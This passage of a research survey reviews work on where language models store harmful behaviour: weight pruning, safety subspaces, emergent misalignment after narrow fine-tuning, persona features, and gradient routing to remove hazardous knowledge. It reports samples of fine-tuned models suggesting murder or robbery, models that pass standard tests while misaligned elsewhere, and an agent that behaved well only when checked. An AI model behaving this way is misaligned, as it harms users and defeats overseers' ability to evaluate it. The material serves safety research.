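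Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. The recovery was incomplete. Some answers had the format of a harmful response but no usable content, and StrongREJECT tended to score these too highly. In one case, a model was asked for a poem praising a genocide and condemned it instead. A second judge, which rated only how useful the text would be to a malicious person, gave the pruned models lower scores than the unpruned ones.

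B-TAP avoids one weakness of the pruning used to find circuits in weight-sparse models. Drori found that removing almost everything except a few nodes can create a behaviour that the complete model doesn't have. Orgad and colleagues remove only a few weights and leave the rest intact, so any abilities that remain were already in the complete model. They may still have damaged something that harmful answers depend on without finding what produces those answers.

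Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a defence that developers could deploy. For that, the method would have to avoid the spillover into harmless subjects and work on models larger than 32 billion parameters. The same approach can target other behaviours, including the broad misalignment that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning.

### A search for safety subspaces

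Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They asked whether safety occupies its own subspace, a small set of directions that developers could protect while fine-tuning a model for something else. Several proposed defences assume that it does.

They started from the change that alignment training makes to each weight matrix, $\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. A standard decomposition ranks the directions of this change by size, and the top $k$ form the columns of a matrix $U_k$. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data and kept only the part of the new change $\Delta_T$ that lies in those directions:

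$$\tilde{\Delta}_T = U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta_T$$

If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should contain much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning and little of the effect of learning mathematics. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the top quarter of these directions preserved 39% of the increase in harmfulness and 35% of the gain in mathematics. Keeping a random quarter preserved 24% and 13%, respectively. Because the alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random ones did, Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning.

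The results for harmfulness and mathematics were less alike in Llama 2 7B. The top quarter preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The alignment directions in this model therefore had more to do with harmfulness than with mathematics, but they were related to both.

In a second experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the part of the change that lay in the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, so it could not remove the harmfulness selectively.

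Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different changes directly. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning affect safety in opposite ways, so one might expect them to share the most directions. They never did, in any layer of the five Llama and Qwen models. The results were similar for a model trained for safety with DPO.

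The last experiment applied the same measure to hidden states. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics problems. This is the least convincing result, because sets of prompts can overlap heavily and still differ in an important way. If harmful and harmless prompts each used 100 directions and shared 99, the overlap would be 0.99, but the remaining direction might be enough to distinguish them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can control refusal in a given model. They deny that this establishes a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training.

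### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they are about different things. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a place where safety training is stored, so that developers could protect it. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that support harmful answers, so that they could delete them. The four abilities show that a model's safe behaviour and its capacity for harm can vary separately.

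Deleting a small set of weights can also change a matrix in many directions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, and 0.001% of them is 168. If no two of these are in the same row or column, deleting them changes the matrix in 168 independent directions. In contrast, a change along one direction can alter all 16.8 million weights. A search for a few dominant directions could therefore easily miss a scattered set of important weights.

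Saha and colleagues found that evidence of separation can depend on the unit of analysis. In small recurrent networks with one type of activation function, they found a clear double dissociation between two tasks when they removed subspaces, but none when they removed individual neurons. In the present case, the reverse happened: separation appeared with individual weights but not with subspaces. Saha and colleagues also studied activations, not weights, so their result supports only the general point that failing to find separation with one kind of unit doesn't rule it out with another.

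Model size may also explain some of the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues studied models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues found no separation in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found separation at 7 billion, but with a considerable loss of general ability, and got their best results at 14 and 32 billion.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026), which also studies subspaces, challenges Ponkshe and colleagues more directly. It reports that the weight changes that would restore refusal lie in a few directions, and that one example of a refusal is enough to approximate those directions. This doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety, since learning something else might use them too.

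*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defence called GuardSpace that restricts fine-tuning to directions chosen using a few hundred prompts. The harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 3.6% with the restriction and 52% without it, while accuracy on the new task was only 0.6 points higher without it. A linear restriction can therefore preserve safety with little loss of accuracy in at least some cases, which Ponkshe and colleagues considered unlikely. Their evidence is stronger against subspaces taken from the largest changes in alignment training than against linear subspaces in general.

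## Why does training on one kind of harm spread to others?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband, one answer suggested having him killed. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Unlike a jailbreak, it appears when people ask harmless questions. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) adds that such a model may still refuse openly harmful requests.

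### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, the assistant writes code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for, and gives no warning. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate of misaligned answers reached about 50% in newer models, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect too.

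One control group of models learned from secure code, and another from insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither group developed emergent misalignment. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause it, and the model may be learning something about the intentions of an assistant that adds security flaws without being asked.

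In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data from the second control did give misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The researchers also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A model can therefore look aligned on a standard test and still be misaligned in contexts that resemble its training.

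### How broad is the misalignment?

Most studies use a small set of questions, often only eight. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. If $r$ is the rate of a misaligned behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

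$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 counts as 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
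| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Training on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift, so the effect comes from the bad answers. The effect varies across behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the usual eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on those questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. A single misalignment rate therefore shows roughly how much a model has changed, but little about which behaviours changed.

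Some of the change may simply be damage to the models. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, and because the researchers discard incoherent answers, the measured shifts describe only the coherent ones. Ministral also lost general ability, which could account for part of its high score. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability but showed far less misalignment, so damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen3.8-27B's apparent immunity may come from an unusual architecture that the fine-tuning method reaches only in part.

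The evidence on reversing the effect is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

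### Persona features

OpenAI's explanation is that training on bad answers strengthens characters the model learned during pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes harmful behavior to spread, while training on correct advice doesn't. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

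To see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and listed the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models less misaligned.

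The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several other features respond to sarcasm. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code or give bad medical advice, so strengthening that character makes the training answers more probable and lowers the loss. The character also does other harmful things that were not in the training data.

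The ten features were chosen from 1,000 for their steering effect, so steering with them was bound to work. Subtracting them provides better evidence, as does the rise in the toxic persona feature, which separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, although the grader supplied only a score for each answer. This suggests that the broad behaviour is easy to produce, perhaps because the model already represents it.

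However, one character doesn't explain everything. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with one feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for the likely origin of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

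### A shared direction in the activations

Soligo and colleagues took a simpler approach, which Wang and colleagues describe. They computed a direction $d$ as the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers, a method also used in the work on refusal. Adding $d$ to the original model made it misaligned. Removing $d$ from models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned, which suggests that different kinds of bad data lead to the same internal change.

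Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this holds only for similar datasets. They computed such directions for a wider range of training data, including medical advice rewritten as code without changing its content:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
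| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions seem to depend on the format of the data at least as much as on its subject. Format also affected behaviour, since the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average.

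Li and colleagues then tried to repair an Olmo model that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result covers only one pair of datasets in one model, but it clearly contradicts the prediction that one direction works everywhere.

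This result also seems to conflict with the toxic persona feature, which rose in GPT-4o whether the training data was code or advice. Both results can be true if each direction is a mixture of features. Suppose bad medical advice strengthens a persona feature by 1 and a feature for giving advice by 3, while insecure code strengthens the persona feature by 1 and a feature for code by 3. If the features are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two mixtures is only $1/10$, even though both include the persona feature. The example doesn't explain why removing the wrong direction made the model worse.

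### A shared direction in the weights

Fierro and Roger (2026) studied how fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. In this kind of work, researchers treat the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, $\Delta W$, as a direction. To test whether the direction causes a behaviour, they add it to a model's weights, or subtract it, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. Orgad and colleagues report that Fierro and Roger found shared misaligned directions in the updates that cause emergent misalignment, and built on this kind of arithmetic to suppress harmful behaviour.

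A change in the weights and a shift in the activations can be two descriptions of one event. The smallest possible update to a matrix is the product of two vectors, $\Delta W = b\,a^{\top}$, and Domingues and colleagues note that updates this simple can cause emergent misalignment. Its effect on a hidden state $h$ is

$$\Delta W h = (a \cdot h)\, b$$

The output always moves along $b$, a direction in the activations. The size of the shift is proportional to $a \cdot h$, which measures how well the prompt's hidden state $h$ matches $a$. If $a \cdot h$ is 2.0 for a request for advice and 0.1 for a request to translate a sentence, the shift is 20 times larger for the advice request. The same weights could therefore push a model towards misalignment mainly on prompts that resemble its training data.

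### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues asked whether emergent misalignment depends on particular weights. They used three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. They took example answers from a model fine-tuned on one of these datasets, then found the weights that support those answers, using the same scoring method as for harmful requests. They deleted these weights from the original model before fine-tuning it.

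Pruning reduced broad misalignment in all three models and all three domains. In one example, a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice recommended a marketplace scam to someone who wanted to make money quickly. After the same training, the pruned version suggested buying cheap goods and reselling them. Pruning weights found with one domain often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect.

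The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on. A judge scored this behaviour from 0 to 10 on 1,000 of the prompts used to choose the weights. Models scored no more than 0.54 before fine-tuning and high afterwards, and pruned and unpruned versions differed very little. Pruning therefore didn't work by simply preventing the models from learning. It also reduced general ability somewhat, including a significant drop in coding for one Qwen model.

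The researchers also deleted the weights behind harmful answers to requests before fine-tuning the models. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with a harmful request therefore seems to depend on largely different weights from volunteering harm in reply to a harmless question. Rao and colleagues found a similar separation in behaviour. Their misaligned models showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests.

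The transfer between domains is less general than it may appear, because all three datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for this kind of data. The shared weights might support misalignment in general, or only the transfer of bad advice from one subject to another.

### Which explanations compete?

The explanations based on persona features, activation directions and weight changes are mostly compatible. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the new weights shift the activations, and part of that shift may consist of stronger persona features. The explanations differ on whether every kind of bad data leads to the same change.

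*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a credible alternative explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier alignment. Wang and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version, in which losing safety training is enough to cause broad misalignment. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without teaching it to refuse. If the simplest version were right, this model should have been broadly misaligned from the start, but it gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model became after the same fine-tuning. However, it had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have eroded that.

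Li and colleagues favour explaining the effect as ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the hidden states of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer, both of which make the correlation look stronger. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

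Li and colleagues take this as evidence against an evil persona, because instructing a model to be evil produced no consistent link with distance. But the results varied widely between models, and in Olmo the correlation was nearly the same with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). As the weight example shows, a persona that training has tied to certain contexts would also be stronger on prompts close to those contexts.

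One argument for why training doesn't just teach the narrow behaviour, summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, is that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data with a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower loss. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models suggest that a narrow solution exists, but that training doesn't normally produce it.

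Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models, data and code, so nobody has tested them against one another. One useful experiment would be to choose weights using bad medical advice, delete them, and fine-tune the same model on insecure code while tracking its persona features:

| Broad misalignment after pruning | Persona features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
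| Much lower | Stay low | One mechanism, described at different levels |
| Much lower | Still rise | Persona features are not enough, or the deleted weights act after them |
| Unchanged | Still rise | A shared persona that different data strengthens through different weights |
| Unchanged | Stay low | Insecure code works by another route |

The experiment would need a model that reliably becomes misaligned when trained on insecure code. It would also need test prompts both with and without code, because the usual eight questions can miss the effect entirely.

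## What have interpretable designs shown about harmful content?

The research described so far on toxic wording, refusal, harmful answers and emergent misalignment used ordinary models. Nobody chose where those models would represent harm, so the mechanisms found in them are evidence of what normal training produces. In most studies of harm in interpretable designs, researchers instead choose a part of the model to represent harm, train it with labels and then test whether it works. A successful test shows that people can install a control for harm, but it doesn't show that ordinary models contain anything like it, or how those models come to write harmful text.

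### A chatbot with four labelled neurons

Sun and colleagues turned CB-LLM into a chatbot by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on two datasets, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat. The chatbot has four labelled neurons. One is active when the user's request is benign and another when it is harmful. Raising the third neuron's activation makes the chatbot answer benignly, and raising the fourth's makes it answer toxically.

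The chatbot told harmful requests from benign ones with 99.96% accuracy on the test set, and its replies matched the chosen setting 91.37% of the time. If the test used both settings equally often, a chatbot unaffected by the setting would match it about half the time.

The detection figure is less impressive because the test requests resemble the training requests. If most of the harmful requests came from one dataset and most of the benign ones from the other, a neuron that responded only to the datasets' styles could score almost as well. The test also doesn't show how the neuron would respond to disguised requests, which weaken the harm signals in some ordinary models.

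An operator can use CB-LLM's reply control to keep the chatbot's answers benign, but anyone else who can change the activations can use it to make them toxic. Refusal directions in ordinary models can be misused in the same way, but an attacker has to find them first, whereas CB-LLM's control is already labeled. Sun and colleagues also had to train the chatbot to give toxic replies so that there was something for the neuron to control.

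CB-LLM has separate neurons for recognising a harmful request and for deciding how to reply. Zhao and colleagues needed steering experiments to establish a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in ordinary models. In CB-LLM the separation follows from the training labels, so it isn't independent support for their finding.

### Steerling-8B's harmful outputs

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for correcting Steerling-8B. Someone who sees a harmful output first looks up the concepts that contributed most to it and retrieves similar passages from the training data. They can then suppress those concepts, or overwrite the model's concept activations with the ones it has for the sentence "I cannot help with that."

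Guide Labs tried this on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a safety dataset. The base model gave harmful responses to 80% of the prompts. Combining suppression with overwriting reduced this to 29%. The company reports that this was a bigger improvement than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a Llama, so the comparison also reflects differences between the base models.

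The drop to 29% is weak evidence about which concepts produce harmful answers. Overwriting the activations with those of a refusal should make the model refuse almost any request, even one for a recipe, so someone still has to decide when to use this method. Suppressing the concepts behind a particular output is a better test of whether they caused it, but Guide Labs reports only one combined figure for the two methods. It also acknowledges that it focused on safety rather than broader capabilities.

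The 80% figure may overstate how much usable help the base model gives. In Guide Labs' main example, the uncorrected answer to a question about explosives lists household objects such as clothespins and bottle caps, with no working detail.

The more careful measurements of steering concern ordinary subjects. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Adding a concept raised a judge model's average score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered its score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. If the scale runs from 0 to 2, as it does in Madsen and colleagues' report, the steered texts averaged less than half the maximum score for the concept's presence. Both this test and Madsen and colleagues' test measured adding concepts, but preventing harm mostly means removing them. Nguyen illustrates removal with an example about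 a tenant's deposit.

Guide Labs also writes that it can trace harmful outputs directly to their sources in the training data. The method averages the model's hidden states over a passage of output, and a small network translates the result into the format of a search index built with a different model. The search then returns the most similar of 11 billion training passages. Madsen and colleagues make a weaker claim about this method, calling it a proxy for influence and not a causal account, because estimating what the model would have written without a given passage would take too much computation at this scale.

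In one of Guide Labs' own examples, the search returned passages about Abraham Lincoln for the output "Barack Obama was the 44th US president". The model can't have learned from those passages that Obama was the 44th president. Likewise, a forum post about weapons may share a subject with a harmful output without being its source. The search could still help developers find the kind of text they might want to filter out.

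### Removing MONET's toxic experts

MONET was trained without labels for harm, so experiments on it reveal more about how a model organises toxic text on its own. Park and colleagues measured the correlation between how strongly the router used each expert and how toxic the text was, then removed every expert whose correlation was above a threshold.

The toxicity columns give the average score of the most toxic continuation for toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier's score on hateful prompts from ToxiGen. General ability is the average score on eight benchmarks.

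| Threshold | RealToxicityPrompts: experts removed | Toxicity | General ability | ToxiGen: experts removed | Toxicity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 0.795 | 0.478 | 0% | 0.642 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 0.479 | 1.4% | 0.643 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 0.478 | 5.4% | 0.504 | 0.473 |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 0.467 | 15.0% | 0.430 | 0.455 |

Removing the MONET experts most closely linked to toxicity had almost no effect. To cut toxicity by about a third, Park and colleagues had to remove about one expert in seven, including many whose correlation with toxicity was barely above 0.05. Even then, the model produced at least one toxic continuation for 56% of the toxic prompts, down from 93%. Although each expert was meant to have one meaning, toxic behaviour seems to be spread thinly across many experts. Yang and colleagues similarly found that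 in ordinary models, DPO reduces toxicity through small changes to most neurons.

The loss of general ability is also larger than it looks. Guessing on these eight benchmarks would score about 0.32, so the fall from 0.478 to 0.455 removes about 14% of the model's advantage over chance.

Removing experts reduced toxicity by about as much on ToxiGen's politely worded prejudice as on RealToxicityPrompts. This is encouraging, since methods based on swear words could easily miss prejudice without them. But Park and colleagues, who describe their selection criteria as basic, removed different shares of experts for the two benchmarks, so they apparently chose the experts separately for each. The experts linked to crude insults may not be the ones linked to polite prejudice.

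It is also unclear how much MONET's design helped. Suau and colleagues more than halved the toxicity score of Mistral-7B, an ordinary model, by damping neurons they had chosen after training.

### Choosing where a capability is stored

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way for developers to choose which weights will store what a model learns about a dangerous subject, and to delete those weights after training.

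In ordinary training, the program works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for every weight, so any text can change any part of the model. Gradient routing blocks some of these gradients, depending on the text. If a layer's output is $a$ and the mask for the current text is $m$, the program passes on

$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\text{stop}$ keeps a value but lets no gradient through. The sum is always equal to $a$, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. Where $m$ is 0, however, the text can't change the model through that part of the layer's output.

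Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a single word. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and, wherever the next word was "California", let gradients through only one number of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once part of the model is useful for a subject, it also helps predict related text, so other parts are less likely to learn the same thing.

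Absorption is the method's main advantage over data filtering, in which developers remove texts on a dangerous subject before training but can remove only those that someone has identified. To compare the two methods, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. They added extra neurons, routed words from labelled forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

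When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to this fine-tuning. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, more so as more text was routed.

In a more realistic test, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. The biology text in the table comes from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

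| Increase in loss | Biology text | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| After repair on web text and retraining on two biology passages | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The deletion at first damaged the model's general ability slightly more than its ability in biology, and it became selective only after the repair. An increase of 0.18 means the model gave the right next token about 17% less probability on average. The effect was nearly as large without the 20 routed words, but the model still had most of its ability to predict text about viruses.

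### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the subject they want to remove. Each text then affects training according to its label:

| Text | When the model makes its prediction | Weights that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | The whole model is active | Only the reserved weights |
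| Labelled as something else | The reserved weights are zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole model is active | All weights |

For a labelled biology text, the program computes all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the unreserved weights to zero just before the update and leaves those of the reserved weights unchanged. The earlier method blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also altered the gradients of the remaining weights.

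The texts in the second row train the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the program sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering).

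At any given level of general ability, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than strict filtering did. But the model needed about 5 to 6% more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability.

To test whether the knowledge was gone or merely suppressed, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

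| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |

RMU is a post-hoc method that corrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject. Fine-tuning undid its effect about seven times faster than it undid the effect of masking. Masking was as durable as strict filtering, but some of this durability may reflect a weaker model overall. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in training, when their general ability matched the masked model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model recovered at the same rate as a weakly filtered one.

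Masking probably removes more knowledge of biology than filtering does, because many articles not labeled as biology still contain some biology. A filtered model learns from these articles with all of its weights. If absorption works, a masked model learns their biology mostly with its reserved weights, which are then deleted.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training a model on English and Spanish stories, then trying to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the hidden amount. If they had instead filtered out the labeled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all 144 million hidden tokens. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters,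 but that is a narrow range of very small models, and Spanish is probably easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from medicine.

The researchers also compared how strongly different texts would change different weights. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

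### Larger models and several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects. They added small removable modules to every MLP layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for a company's private code. A text on virology always trains the virology module, but half the time it also trains the shared weights, so the separation is deliberately incomplete.

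Developers can offer different versions of one model by switching modules on and off. Getting the same versions by filtering would require training five separate models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those of filtering. Removal also held up much better than post-hoc methods under fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that even a filtered model would partly recover with much more fine-tuning data.

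Removing a module again removes the capability only partly. In a smaller test on children's stories, the model without the module for stories about deadlines still wrote them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model trained on filtered data wrote them as well as an ordinary model at 65%. Other stories evidently teach much of the same skill, and neither method can prevent that without damaging the rest of the model.

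*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a related idea to much more capable mixture-of-experts models. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions and MMLU's general-knowledge questions. Guessing would give about 25% on both.

| Model | WMDP: original | WMDP: REX | WMDP: RMU | MMLU: original | MMLU: REX | MMLU: RMU |
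|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 44.1 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

REX lowered all three models' scores on hazardous biology to near chance, but it also lowered each model's general knowledge score by 4 to 6 points. RMU removed less hazardous knowledge from two of the models while barely reducing their general knowledge, and it did better than REX on both tests with Gemma 4. Removable experts therefore have no clear advantage on these scores. They might resist fine-tuning better than RMU, which did badly in Shilov and colleagues' test, but multiple-choice scores don't measure that resistance.

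### Removing knowledge or removing behaviour

Removing a model's knowledge of virology has different effects from removing its ability to give harmful answers. After Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that support harmful answers, their models could still recognise most harmful requests and explain the danger. A model without virology would probably be worse at both, and of little use to someone developing a vaccine. This is one reason Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping the complete model for trusted users. Removing specialist knowledge also doesn't prevent harm that requires none, such as abuse, and it helps little when users supply the missing information in the prompt. Filtering has this second weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have it too.

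Gradient routing can also target behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to move around a grid with two kinds of goal, and wanted it to seek only one of them. They routed what it learned about each goal to a separate module, then used only the module for the wanted goal. This worked to some extent even when they could check only 1% of cases to see which goal the agent had reached. An agent trained in the usual way, penalised if it reached the wrong goal while someone was checking, learned to avoid that goal only when it was being checked.

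*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to language models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The method routes unwanted behaviour into adapters, small sets of weights added to a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. The monitors that label this behaviour systematically miss some kinds of misconduct, which the adapters must absorb without labels.

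Of the findings from these installed mechanisms, absorption probably comes closest to a discovery about how models learn. The model stored "Sacramento" with "California", and unlabelled Spanish with labelled Spanish, although nobody specified those groupings. But the researchers had already chosen a place for each subject and used labelled examples to train it there. The results show that related content tends to gather around such a place, not that ordinary training would create one. Orgad and colleagues' evidence that alignment training concentrates harmful answers in fewer weights bears more directly on that question, because nobody chose those weights in advance.

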